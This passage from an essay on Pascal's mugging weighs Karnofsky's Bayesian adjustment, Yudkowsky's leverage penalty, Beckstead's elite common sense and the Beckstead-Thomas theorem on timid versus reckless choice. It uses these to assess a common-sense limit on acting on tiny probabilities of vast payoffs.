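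Another reply is that the trouble arises only with absurdly large numbers. Yudkowsky put the future humanity could create in the reachable universe at very roughly 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, and the prior probability of being among the few who can shape that future is around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence. A person gets them by looking around the room, since hardly anyone except an early human on Earth would have her experiences. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out work to prevent human extinction.

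If the sky really opened, Yudkowsky would decide that his prior had been wrong. A person with well-judged priors should practically never see strong evidence for something she had singled out and given a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If she does, she should reconsider the reasoning that produced the number instead of just multiplying it by a billion. The mugger can't exploit this by asking her to imagine the evidence, because she revises her prior only when she actually sees it. Yudkowsky admitted that this was logically incoherent, but defended it as reasonable for a mind with limited computing power. It sounds like what a sensible person would do, but it doesn't provide a formula for setting a prior.

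Philosophers call a prior of this kind dogmatic because it settles the matter before any evidence comes in. The usual complaint is that it derives a belief about the world from a conclusion about how to act. A defender on the Effective Altruism Forum answers that Occam's razor has the same weakness. If we start by treating every sequence of coin tosses as equally likely, then even after 99 heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50%. We learn from experience only because we began by favouring simple patterns, and we can't justify that without circularity. A reader objected that usefulness alone would equally support a razor with an arbitrary exception for one favoured hypothesis. The comparison shows that everyone needs a prior, but it gives little reason to choose one that penalises large effects.

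### Karnofsky's adjustment

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argues that a rough estimate of an act's value is only a noisy measurement. He thinks we should combine it with what we already know from experience about how much good acts of that sort usually do.

His example is online reviews. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate handles this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. Three five-star reviews then produce a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

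Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky uses standard deviations to express uncertainty. (In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate be X, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation e. The adjusted value is an average of m and X, weighted by how precise each is:

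adjusted value = (m/s² + X/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

Suppose that past experience gives a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an act is worth 1,000,000, but the claim is so rough that its error is also 1,000,000.

- The prior has a weight of 1/1², or 1.
- The claim has a weight of 1/1,000,000², or 10⁻¹².
- The weighted total is 1 × 1 + 1,000,000 × 10⁻¹², or 1.000001.
- Dividing by the total weight, 1 + 10⁻¹², leaves about 1.000001.

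The claim has raised the value of the act by one part in a million. By contrast, someone who improvises a discount, multiplying the claimed value by 0.0001 because they think the claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless, still gets a value of 100. Karnofsky argues that such a discount feels very cautious but is far too small.

In his example, he sets the prior mean to zero, so that zero stands for an average act. When the error equals the claim, X, the formula reduces to X/(X² + 1), so the adjusted value eventually falls as the claim grows. He thinks this fits the intuition that a threat to harm one person unless you hand over $10 should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and much more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3.

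GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* extends this to multiple estimates. With a single rough estimate, the adjusted value peaks at 0.5, when the claim is 1, and then declines as the claim grows. The peak is higher when several independent estimates agree. By the same formula, it is 1 with four estimates, for a claim of 2, and 5 with a hundred, for a claim of 10. Karnofsky concludes that when information is poor, a donor gains more by checking a charity's story from several angles than by looking for a higher estimate.

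### How the prior's shape changes the answer

These results depend on how quickly the prior falls at high values. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, illustrates this with a charity that wants to invent "metawidgets". They have a 49.99% chance of being worth nothing, a 50% chance of being worth 1, and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. The modest outcome contributes 0.5 to the expected value and the extreme outcome contributes 0.01. An analyst then reports that the value is 100. She is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random, so she is four times as likely to report 100 if that is the true value as if it isn't. Her report quadruples the weight of the extreme outcome relative to the modest one, but the expected value rises only from 0.51 to about 0.54.

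The extreme claim barely matters here, as Karnofsky would predict. But if the extreme outcome is worth a million instead of 100, with the same 0.01% chance, it adds 100 to the expected value before the report and about 400 after it. The analyst is no more reliable than before; the only change is that the prior no longer makes extreme values rare enough to offset their size.

A normal prior makes them extraordinarily rare. As the reply notes, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean itself. Many people think that the effects of charities vary by factors of ten, which suggests putting the normal curve on a logarithmic scale. Let an ordinary act be worth 1, let the prior have a spread of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), and let the estimate have an error of three orders of magnitude. The claim then has a ninth of the prior's weight,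 so one tenth of its exponent survives:

- A claim of 10³⁰ shrinks to a median of 10³.
- A claim of 10⁶⁰ shrinks to a median of 10⁶.

This is a huge reduction, but the mugger can undo it. Every ten zeros he adds to the promise add one zero to its adjusted value. The median also understates what he gains, because expected utility depends on the mean, and on a logarithmic scale the high values pull the mean above the median. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* credits this correction to Guy Srinivasan. In the first of these two cases, the mean is nearly 11,000, about 11 times the median.

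Karnofsky could answer that three orders of magnitude is much too small an error to assume for a claim made by a man in an alley. With these settings, a claim of 10³⁰ lies more than nine standard deviations from the model's prediction, which implies that such claims should never occur, yet muggers plainly make them. The reply reports a similar remark by Yudkowsky, that when the prior and the estimate hardly overlap, something is probably wrong with the assumptions. If the error is 30 orders of magnitude, the claim of 10³⁰ shrinks to a median of about 1.08, too little to justify paying the mugger. Whether to pay therefore depends on how fast the error grows with the claim, and nobody has a way to measure that for offers of this kind.

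The philosopher Toby Ord raised this question about the original model too, in a comment on GiveWell's second post. He doubted that the error should grow in proportion to the claim, and suggested setting it to half the claim or the claim's square root. With half the claim, the adjusted value still peaks and then falls. With the square root, it rises and levels off near 1, so a larger claim never lowers it. Karnofsky defended proportional growth because it keeps the chance that the true value is average or worse the same for every claim, which he thought was right for back-of-the-envelope estimates.

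### Objections to the adjustment

Carl Shulman, another commenter on GiveWell's post, argued that a normal prior conflicts with history. Such a prior gives a charity less than a one in 100 billion chance of being seven standard deviations better than average. Yet smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution in farming did vastly more good than typical spending. Someone who held this prior would have to believe that the records of these successes were a hoax.

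Shulman also drew a conclusion he called the Charity Doomsday Argument. If humanity has a long future, then some past projects, such as tracking dangerous asteroids, were immensely valuable. The prior rules out such projects, so it implies that humanity is doomed. A person could apparently learn this just by thinking about charities. This repeats the Muggle's mistake about dark energy, and it suggests that a prior based on everyday experience can be as dogmatic as a stipulated one.

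Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable but said a log-normal one was defensible. Ord thought even that made the greatest successes too unlikely. Switching to a log-normal prior also creates a problem for Karnofsky, because the mugger's argument is much stronger on a logarithmic scale.

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* warns against counting the prior twice. If the person who made an estimate has already marked it down for seeming too good to be true, a reader who marks it down again will end up with too low an estimate. This matters for careful estimates by researchers, but hardly at all for a mugger's claim, because the mugger has marked nothing down.

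The reply's main argument is that no moderate prior would turn good efforts against extinction into bad ones. Its test case is asteroids. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, or a one in a million chance per century. Preventing it for a century saves 10,000 present lives in expectation. A search costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact, which works out to about $10,000 per life. Each $10,000 also protected a ten-billionth of humanity's future. If that fraction of the future is worth about ten lives, the search was competitive with foreign aid at $1,000 per life. This is convincing because the figures come from geology and telescopes, and adopting a prior strong enough to dismiss them would mean ignoring good evidence.

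Karnofsky replied that he had never meant to rule such projects out. His prior was about how one act compares with the alternatives, which may have large indirect benefits too. He agreed that his adjustment doesn't rule out charities working on extinction risk if they make a strong case for their impact, but he thought it does for a charity whose whole case is that even a tiny chance of success would be worth the money.

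### What is left for the constraint

Someone who accepts a strong enough prior for independent reasons can refuse the original mugger without any special rule. Her credence in his claim is low enough that paying him is a bad bet, so her calculation matches common sense. Ord made a similar point about Karnofsky's essay, which objects to a careless way of calculating expected value but not to the goal of maximizing it.

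Karnofsky relied on common sense more than his formula suggests. In GiveWell's first post, he writes that he trusts his intuitions more than the framework, and would probably keep objecting to such estimates even if the framework were flawed. He suspects that an argument seems to violate common sense when its conclusion lies far outside his prior, so he asks for strong evidence before accepting it. Cluster thinking, as described in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, also makes people more hesitant to act when they are less sure of their reasoning. On this view, common sense is evidence about the estimate, and strong enough opposing evidence can outweigh it. Using common sense as a limit on action is stricter, because it forbids the act even if the estimate stays high.

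That strictness matters most for someone who can't decide between the priors. If the error is three orders of magnitude, the promise of 10³⁰ is worth thousands of ordinary acts. If it is 30 orders of magnitude, the promise is worth about one. Even a 10% credence in the smaller error is enough to make the offer attractive. If she chooses the larger error because it lets her keep her money, she is doing what Hiller and Hasan's Pascal did. The constraint lets her refuse openly on grounds of common sense without changing her beliefs. This is safer than adjusting the belief, because a credence she has forced down to keep her money may later lead her to reject a sound theory of dark energy.

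The leverage penalty also fails against Balfour's second mugger. The mugger's story concerns 10 quadrillion future lives, and Pascal already knows he is one of the roughly eight billion people alive at the critical time. If one of them must decide humanity's fate, the chance that it is Pascal is about one in eight billion. Pascal's own credence in the story was one in a quadrillion, which is already far lower, so the penalty gives him no reason to reduce it. He could still doubt the tale about the brewery, or plan in advance to refuse such offers because he knows he tends to overrate them. But if he keeps his credence after that scrutiny and the mugger next demands a murder, only a limit on action will stop him from committing it.

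The constraint can also block an action that the corrected estimate rightly supports. When the sky opens and the planets move, the evidence favours paying five dollars, and a person who refused because paying had seemed absurd a minute earlier would be behaving like the Muggle. She has to judge what violates common sense in light of everything she has seen.

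## Deciding what counts as an extreme violation of common sense

The constraint is one sentence long and includes no test for which acts it forbids. Beckstead's dissertation comes closest to providing working instructions, although he designed them for a slightly different problem.

### Beckstead's mixed strategy

By the third part of his seventh chapter, Beckstead has two kinds of theory to choose from, reckless and timid. Under a reckless theory, one should give up a sure and excellent outcome for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently better one. Expected utility with no limit on value is reckless, which is why Pascal hands over his wallet in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. Under a timid theory, one should at some point refuse a tiny extra risk, however much the payoff grows. Beckstead thinks both kinds give believable answers in many cases and absurd answers in others,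 and that people may have to make decisions about the far future before anyone finds a better theory.

In the meantime, he prefers to use different theories in different circumstances, choosing reckless or timid reasoning depending on which gives plausible results. He prefers this to applying one theory everywhere, or to giving up on theories and relying on intuition.

Beckstead argues against relying on a single theory by comparing theories to software. A program is most likely to go wrong in untested settings, with extreme inputs, or after someone has patched a fault without understanding it. For example, a division program used mostly on positive whole numbers may fail when given zero or a very small fraction. Tiny chances of enormous payoffs are both untested and extreme cases for a theory. Putting a ceiling on value is a patch that stops the absurd gambles but leads to strange choices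 elsewhere. Beckstead says that every approach he has seen, including common sense, is "buggy" in some cases.

Beckstead agrees with the obvious complaint that the mixture is inconsistent. He hopes this means a better approach is possible, but he doesn't think people should stop using the mixture until they have one. By 1903, mathematicians had proved that Georg Cantor's set theory contained contradictions, but they kept using it, taking care to avoid nonsensical conclusions, until Ernst Zermelo produced the first axiomatic version in 1908. Physicists use both quantum mechanics and general relativity, even though the two contradict each other, and apply each only to the problems where they trust it. A consistent replacement invented on the spot would probably do worse, because nobody would have learned where it fails.

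These examples are easier to judge than the case they are meant to support. Physicists can use experiments to find out where each theory works, but nobody can check the right answer to a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble. Beckstead admits that ethics has few external checks of this kind. His strategy therefore depends mostly on judgments about what is "plausible", and he has no formula for making them.

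Beckstead specifically recommends using ordinary expected utility to compare finite outcomes, and timid reasoning only when an infinite payoff competes with a finite one. Recklessness about finite prizes does not deeply disturb him, and he finds it fairly believable that for any probability, some prize is worth that chance. But Bostrom's mugger promises only finite rewards, so if Pascal took the recommendation literally, he would still decide by expected utility. The constraint applies Beckstead's general idea to finite payoffs as well.

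Beckstead defends the strategy as the best available to people with limited minds, not as the correct theory, and he expects that more rational versions of us would not use it. He is more critical of relying on intuition alone. The paradoxes about long shots arise because people's intuitions conflict, so he doesn't see how these paradoxes could be a reason to trust intuition more. When intuitions are this unreliable, he would look for general principles that fit most of them.

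He later described some second thoughts in his interview with Muehlhauser. He had written at length about how intuition fails, but hardly at all about how attempts to correct it fail. Correcting intuition with theory is like patching software you don't understand, and may cause errors where nobody thinks to look. Most attempts at innovation fail, and people seem to cope reasonably well with inconsistent intuitions. He called some of these points weak, but they give the constraint some support. Someone who calculates freely and stops only at extreme violations of common sense can still benefit from a good theory while limiting the damage from a bad one.

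### The act, the belief or the sacrifice

A rule against violating common sense could apply to the outward act, the belief behind it, or the size of the sacrifice. If it applied only to the outward act, it would allow Pascal to pay the mugger, because people give five dollars to strangers every day out of pity. A rule about beliefs would also allow the payment, because Pascal doesn't believe the mugger. He gives him one chance in 10 quadrillion, which is hardly credulous. A ban on acting on strange beliefs would also stop people from acting on strange discoveries that are true. The size of the sacrifice is a poor guide as well, because the mugger wants only five dollars, while few people would call parents mad for selling their house to pay for a child's operation.

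*A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (Beckstead 2014) quotes a remark by Karnofsky that suggests a better answer. Karnofsky wants to be someone who would happily pay $1 for a robust (reliable and correct) 10/N chance of saving N lives, however huge N is, but who would refuse $1 to a random person on the street who claims he will save N lives with it. A person who gave the stranger's claim the same 10/N probability would calculate ten expected lives in both cases. The price and the promised benefit are also the same, so the difference must lie in what supports the probability. On this view, the rule should apply to an act together with the reason for doing it. Giving five dollars out of pity is fine, but giving it because of a tiny probability that nothing supports offends common sense.

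The policy behind paying the five dollars is extreme, even though it seems odd to call the loss of so little money an extreme violation of anything. If one promise justifies giving up five dollars, a bigger promise justifies giving up a savings account. Someone who pays for this reason is following a policy of giving everything she has to anyone who can name a large enough number.

She could reply that her policy is to spend at most five dollars on any wild story. The constraint has little force against that policy, which is merely silly. But the five-dollar limit doesn't come from the calculation. She is already using common sense to restrict the calculation, and disagrees with other people only about where to set the limit.

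### Whose common sense counts

People may agree less about common sense than the name suggests. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* describes a way to measure how widely people share it, developed by Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania. They analysed ratings from 2,046 participants from varied backgrounds. Knowledge at Wharton reports Whiting's conclusion that each person's idea of common sense may be unique. The constraint can work despite a lot of disagreement because it needs people to agree only about extreme cases. But the finding suggests that it is risky to consult only one's own sense of the absurd.

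Beckstead's idea of elite common sense, from *Common sense as a prior*, offers a way to choose the judges. It has three steps:

1. Find out what people believe about the question if they are trustworthy by clear indicators that many others would accept.
2. Identify the information and analysis that you can add.
3. Try to work out what those people would make of it, and adopt a similar view.

The indicators might include academic or business success, or success in any competitive field that rewards accurate predictions and good decisions. Beckstead leaves the list open but insists that other people should accept the indicators, because the people who impress us most tend to share our strengths and blind spots. If he consulted the 20 smartest people he had met, he would know roughly what they thought, but their errors would resemble his. A panel of leading academics, business people and heads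 of state would be more varied, but he would have little idea what most of them would say. He accepts a compromise between consulting a varied group and consulting people whose views he knows.

He also recommends trying to convince a broad coalition of such people, which is different from beating them in an argument. An ordinary student who believes in evolution would lose a debate with the world's cleverest creationist, but Beckstead thinks the student should hardly change his mind. Bostrom's Pascal similarly can't find the flaw in the mugger's mathematics, and he treats this as a reason to pay. But losing an argument on the spot to a practised talker is weak evidence that the talker is right, and the mugger would find it much harder to convince a few dozen sensible people who had a week to think about it.

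For the same reason, Beckstead gives more weight to people's conclusions than to their stated reasons. His example is a folk remedy in Java for children with night blindness. Healers dripped juice from roasted lamb's liver into the child's eyes, then fed the child the rest of the liver, which they did not count as part of the treatment. The meal was the part that worked, because liver is rich in vitamin A. A person may likewise be right to refuse a mugger without being able to explain why. The parallel is limited, since the remedy lasted because children got better, and nobody has experience with payoffs of 10¹⁸ happy days, though people have plenty with swindlers.

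Beckstead's reply to the objection that elite common sense is often wrong also sets a standard for overruling it. A person can learn that traders misprice certain assets without learning anything about her own ability to price them. To justify trusting her own judgment over theirs, she needs evidence that the error affects her less, and ideally evidence that would persuade other people.

A sharper objection came up in the comments under the essay, where Wei Dai described how the companies behind Blu-ray discs bought a copy-protection system that an analyst expected to last ten years. Users could break it within a month of the first discs that used it. Dai suspected that most cryptographers had privately thought such systems hopeless, but that the executives had no way of finding this out. Beckstead answered that the executives should have relied on generally trustworthy people, and that elite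 common sense may have been wrong in this case. Yudkowsky worried that people would choose the relevant elite after the fact to get the answer they wanted, and called this "No True Elite". He thought it would be more honest to tell people to make their best guess about whom to trust. Beckstead replied that people should choose their indicators in advance and stick to them.

The framework is weak on bets that risk little, could gain a lot and resolve quickly. Beckstead also finds it less helpful in religion and politics, because people there are often unwilling to examine arguments with the aim of being right. He expects people to try harder to be accurate when mistakes would soon hurt them, but not necessarily when the rewards are far off. The coalition's opinion of a vast, distant benefit is therefore less reliable than its opinion of how the act will affect people nearby this week.

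Elite common sense is a method for deciding what to believe, so the constraint has to extend it to action. The steps can stay much the same. A person finds out how trustworthy people regard acts of this kind, then gives them the evidence and the calculation and asks whether they would still think that nobody should do it. But people who agree about the facts may still care about different things. A coalition of comfortable professionals might call a large gift to strangers mad just because they wouldn't make it themselves. The useful question is therefore whether the act is reasonable for someone who has this evidence and wants to do this much good, not whether the judges would do it themselves.

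### How extreme, and how absolute

Most people would never put their savings into a new restaurant, but they don't think nobody should. Beckstead's test of convincing a coalition can help separate merely unusual acts from extreme violations. If a fair number of sensible people would call an act reasonable once they had heard the whole argument, the constraint should not rule it out, even if most of them would not do it. An act is an extreme violation when nearly all of them would still confidently say nobody should do it.

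In practice, nobody can assemble the coalition, but a person can ask a few people. She should include some who don't share her enthusiasms and would lose nothing by telling her she is wrong.

The veto has to hold however large the promised payoff, since a mugger can always promise enough to outweigh a fixed penalty for absurdity. *The train to crazy town* describes a general version of this problem, drawn from the economist Tyler Cowen. It starts with an obvious choice, such as whether to give your wallet to someone who promises nothing, and keeps adding small amounts of utility to the bad option. Either the additions eventually outweigh everything else you care about, or each one matters less than the last until further additions hardly count.

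The essay leans towards the view that no single scale can compare every pair of options. It quotes a conversation in which Cowen suggests that utilitarian calculation is a "mid-scale theory", useful for questions such as rent control and tariffs but not for infinite values or the whole of nature. The constraint similarly lets expected utility decide only within a certain range, beyond which a larger number makes no difference. A softer design would limit how much any one argument can count instead of forbidding the act.

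The veto should not hold regardless of the evidence, as the case of the moving planets showed. Stakes can also matter when the facts are well established. Sensible people approve of breaking down a door to reach a child in a burning house, and they would approve even more readily if ten children were inside. The number of children affects the decision because it affects what sensible people think of the act. The rule does not allow someone to hear their verdict, multiply the payoff by a trillion and then override them.

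### When refusing is the violation

The constraint rules out only certain *actions*, but failing to act can also conflict with common sense. In a conservation case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a community uses up its resources. People live slightly better for two centuries, and then much worse for many centuries. The community's choice also affects who is born, so the later people can't complain that conservation would have made them better off, because they would never have existed. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* notes that conserving the resources still seems obviously important, even to people who struggle to explain why using their own theories.

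In another example Beckstead gave Muehlhauser, world leaders decide to build a system to deflect asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. They then learn that a large and happy civilization existed long ago in an unreachable part of the universe, and conclude that the asteroid system matters much less than they thought. That seems unreasonable, even though the leaders would only lose interest in a project.

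A person should apply the same test to refusing as to acting. This makes no difference to the mugging, because almost everyone would approve of refusing. It does matter to an official who must either shoot down a hijacked airliner or let it hit a full stadium. Both options are terrible, so a rule against terrible options would forbid both. She has to compare them and choose the one that sensible people would find easier to defend. The veto therefore works only when at least one option is acceptable.

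### Four cases

Paying the mugger $5 is outwardly harmless, and a few kind listeners may say it's only five dollars. Few of them would still defend paying once they heard that the same reason would support handing over a house. Someone following the constraint should refuse because of the policy behind the payment. If she is sure she will pay only once, and never more than five dollars, it hardly matters what she does.

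Suppose that a woman earns $50,000 a year and gives a tenth of it to a speculative project, a group that plans for pandemics worse than any on record. Her money will probably make no difference. But a tenth is a traditional share for religious giving, and sensible people support many causes whose effects they can't measure. They can also understand how the group might help and ask what it has done so far. Her gift is unusual but not extreme, so the constraint lets her decide using her best estimate of what the group achieves. If she instead gave the $5,000 to muggers in a thousand payments of five dollars, sensible people would try to stop her. The share of her income is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

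Giving away everything is the hardest of the four cases. Religious traditions honour people who gave up all they owned, and some sensible people would defend a single woman with a steady job who gave her savings to a well-tested charity. Almost none would defend a father who emptied his children's savings for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast benefit. His reason is much weaker, and his children bear part of the cost without having agreed to it. Giving everything also removes the chance to correct a mistake. If the estimated benefit turns out next year to be far too high, a donor who gave a tenth can send her next gift elsewhere, while one who gave everything may have nothing left to give. The constraint clearly forbids the father's gift, but it is unclear whether it forbids a childless donor from giving everything to a project that a few experts take seriously.

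*Seriously harming someone for a vast remote benefit.* The reasoning of Balfour's second mugger could lead Pascal to commit murder. The harm would be certain, immediate and permanent, and the victim would not have consented, while the benefit would depend on a long series of guesses. Nearly everyone would reject the act after hearing the argument, and ordinary morality forbids it anyway. Beckstead's strategy does not address this case directly, because he ranks outcomes in his dissertation by how good or bad they are for the world and explicitly sets other moral considerations aside. Someone can accept everything he says about the value of the future and still believe it is wrong to kill for it. Anyone who compares such a killing to shooting down the hijacked airliner has to show that their evidence is as good as the official's, because a larger number of potential beneficiaries would not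 make up for weaker evidence.

### Vagueness, redescription and small steps

The case of the childless donor shows how vague the rule is. Beckstead faced the same problem with his own principles. He says that abandoning a good principle because it fails in extreme cases is like refusing to use a thermometer on soup because it would give wrong readings on the surface of the sun. He advises trusting such principles when there is no "funny business", but admits that deciding what counts as funny business depends on intuitive factors that we may not yet be able to formalize.

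A vague rule can still be useful. Courts decide most cases about whether people behaved reasonably without an exact definition of "reasonable". But a judge has no stake in the result, whereas a person who applies the constraint is usually judging her own plan. Real decisions also tend to be ones where the rule is unclear. Hardly anyone meets a wizard in an alley, but some people do wonder whether to give a third of their income to a cause that might be crucial or worthless.

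She can also get past the rule by describing the act differently. Paying the mugger becomes "giving money to a man who asked for it", and the second mugger's request becomes "buying a stranger a drink". Both descriptions are true. A plan to hurt someone can likewise become "protecting future generations". Redescription can also make a sensible act sound foolish. Voting, for example, becomes an hour's errand with a 1 in 10 million chance of mattering. The best protection is to describe the act in terms that its critics would accept, including what would be lost, who would lose it, how likely the act is to work and where that probability came from. The mugger's offer sounds worse as these details are added, but voting still sounds sensible because its odds come from polling and past elections.

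People can also reach an extreme act gradually. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, participants whose opportunities to cheat started small and grew cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), the research paper on the experiment, attributes this to moral disengagement, in which people find ways to stop applying their own standards to what they are doing. The experiment concerned petty dishonesty, not acts meant to serve a great cause. But the mechanism does not depend on the motive, and a person who believes her cause is enormously important can use that belief to excuse each step.

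Suppose that the woman who gives a tenth of her income raises that share by five percentage points each year. After 18 years she is giving away everything she earns, and her friends would have objected if she had proposed this at the start. But no single increase is much stranger than the one before, so none of them would count as an extreme violation under a rule that compares each act with the previous one.

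Beckstead is fairly relaxed about a related danger, the money pump, which is a series of trades that each look like an improvement to the person making them but together leave her worse off. He points out that we never hear of people losing their money this way, and thinks this is probably because they notice what is happening and either change their preferences or stop acting on them. That is probably true when the loss is obvious, but the cheating experiment suggests that people are slower to stop when the steps are small.

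She can protect herself by comparing each step with where she started, and by setting a limit before she begins. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue along similar lines. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about losing his wallet, and Arnauld advises him to allow for the possibility that he will be mistaken about his true expected utilities. They then consider how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings. The advantage of a plan is that Pascal can make it when no mugger is there to offer him a larger payoff.

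A limit that she fixes in advance will still look arbitrary when she reaches it. If she stops at 30% of her income, she has to refuse to give 31%, although the argument for the extra point is almost the same as the argument for going from 29% to 30%. She can say that she needs to stop somewhere and that 30% is as good a place as any. That is a sensible reason to have a limit, but it doesn't explain why giving 31% would be worse than giving 30%. For long shots, Beckstead and Thomas prove that a person who accepts every such step as an improvement must also accept the extreme gamble at the end, unless she gives up transitivity.

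## What the rule costs in consistency, and how formal rules compare

A limit at 30% of income looks arbitrary, but a person who gives money away can accept that. Gambles are harder to handle, because Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking them has at least one serious fault. In their paper's opening example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and you keep accepting as the offers continue. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a less than one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

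### The proof

A reckless theory ranks any chance, however small, of a large enough finite payoff above any sure payoff. A timid theory at some point rejects a slight extra risk, however large the payoff and however strictly one defines "slight". Francis's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, gives everyday examples. Staying at home and running out of toilet paper for fear of the traffic on the way to the shops would be timid. Borrowing £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because tomorrow's lottery ticket might win would be reckless.

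The proof needs only these definitions and transitivity:

1. Start with a prospect that saves 1,000 lives for certain.
2. If the theory is not timid, some larger number of lives makes up for a drop in probability from 1 to 0.999. The new prospect is better than the sure rescue.
3. Apply the same step to the new prospect, then to the one after it. After n steps the probability is 0.999ⁿ, and each prospect is better than the one before.
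4. After 23,015 steps the probability is just under 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 10 billion.
5. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first. It is therefore better to take one chance in 10 billion of saving some vast number of people than to save 1,000 for certain.

The argument does not depend on these exact figures. Another 23,015 steps would bring the probability down to about 10⁻²⁰, and the sure rescue could save a billion people instead of 1,000. Someone who thinks a 0.1% drop is too big can use a smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas also give a version in which each drop is a billionth of 1%, and it takes about 2.3 trillion steps to reach a probability of one in 10 billion.

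If the numbers just above and just below some probability threshold count as close together, one slight drop reaches the threshold and another goes past it. This would answer a critic who says that the acceptable drops keep shrinking as the probability nears the threshold, so that the sequence never crosses it.

The proof doesn't rely on expected utility, and it also works for harms, so it bears on threats like that of Yudkowsky's mugger. Anyone who resists every such threat must hold that at some point no reduction in the suffering at stake, however large, makes up for a slight rise in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less believable than ordinary timidity.

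### What the constraint commits its user to

The theorem is about which prospects are better, while the common-sense constraint is about what to do. Someone who uses the constraint could therefore agree that the one-in-10-billion chance is better and still decline to choose it. Beckstead and Thomas allow for this, since they don't assume that people should always choose the best prospect. But she still has to accept or refuse each of the devil's offers, and her answers form a pattern with the same three possible faults.

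Suppose she judges each swap on its own. Giving up a tenth of a percent for a vastly larger rescue is not an extreme violation of common sense, so she accepts all 23,015 swaps. Yet she would have refused to trade the first prospect directly for the last, so her choices form a cycle. A dealer can use this as a money pump. If she pays a penny for each swap and then £100 to get the certain rescue back, she has lost £330.15 and is back where she began. If nobody will sell it back to her, the outcome is much worse, because 1,000 people she could have saved will almost certainly die.

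She can avoid this by comparing each prospect with the one she started from. She might decide that it would be mad to let the chance of success fall below a half when she could have saved 1,000 people for certain. She then takes 692 swaps and refuses the 693rd, however much the devil adds to the payoff. No series of swaps can lead her in a circle, but she is timid in practice. Her choice also depends on her history. A friend who was given the 692nd prospect would have no certain rescue to compare it with and would make the swap she refuses, even though they hold the same prospect and get the same offer.

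Since the constraint exists to block recklessness, anyone who uses it has to choose between timidity and cyclic preferences. Timidity seems the better choice, because it only makes her miss some good trades, while cyclic preferences can lead her to lose everything she started with. Even if the boundary is vague, there will be a first trade that she refuses, and she doesn't have to know in advance which one it will be.

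Timidity is also stranger than it first appears. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. The first redesign usually saves 10,000 when the winning ticket comes up, but saves only 999 in 1% of those cases. The next usually saves 100,000 and occasionally 998. Each redesign multiplies the number usually saved by ten and, in the unlikely case, saves at most one fewer person, so it is hard to object to any of them. After 1,000 redesigns, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who prefers the original raffle for its slightly higher chance of success must have rejected at least one of the redesigns.

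Common sense might accept the final raffle here, since 9.9% is still a decent chance. But someone who uses the constraint has to be timid at some point, and the same construction works there. If she won't let the chance fall from one in a million to 0.999 in a million, a series of redesigns can start at the first chance and end at the second, so she has to refuse one of them, even though it multiplies the usual rescue by ten and risks a single life only in a one-in-a-billion case.

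### A ceiling on value

A formal rule can at least show where it becomes timid. Suppose that value is bounded, and that the value of saving n lives is

v(n) = n / (n + 10¹⁰).

Every extra life adds value, but the total never reaches 1. A gamble with probability p of success is therefore always worth less than p, so it can be better than a certain rescue only if p is greater than the value of that rescue.

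| Lives saved for certain | Value | A gamble must offer a chance above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 0.9901 | 99.01% |
| 10 trillion | 0.9990 | 99.90% |

With the ceiling, Bostrom's Pascal can keep his wallet. His credence in the mugger's promise was 10⁻¹⁶, so no promise is worth as much as 10⁻¹⁶ to him. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day. If a life has 20,000 days, as Balfour's mugger assumed, that day is worth about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 50 times more than the promise. But if Pascal's credence had been 10⁻¹³, a large enough promise would have been worth nearly 10⁻¹³, or 20 times the wallet. The ceiling stops the mugger from winning by promising ever more, but Pascal can still lose his wallet if he gives the promise too much credence.

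The rule also handles the devil's offers well. A person who starts with one life saved for certain and receives tenfold offers takes 13 swaps and ends up with a 98.7% chance of saving 10 trillion people. She would refuse the next swap whatever its payoff, because a 99.9% chance of reaching the ceiling is worth slightly less than 10 trillion lives.

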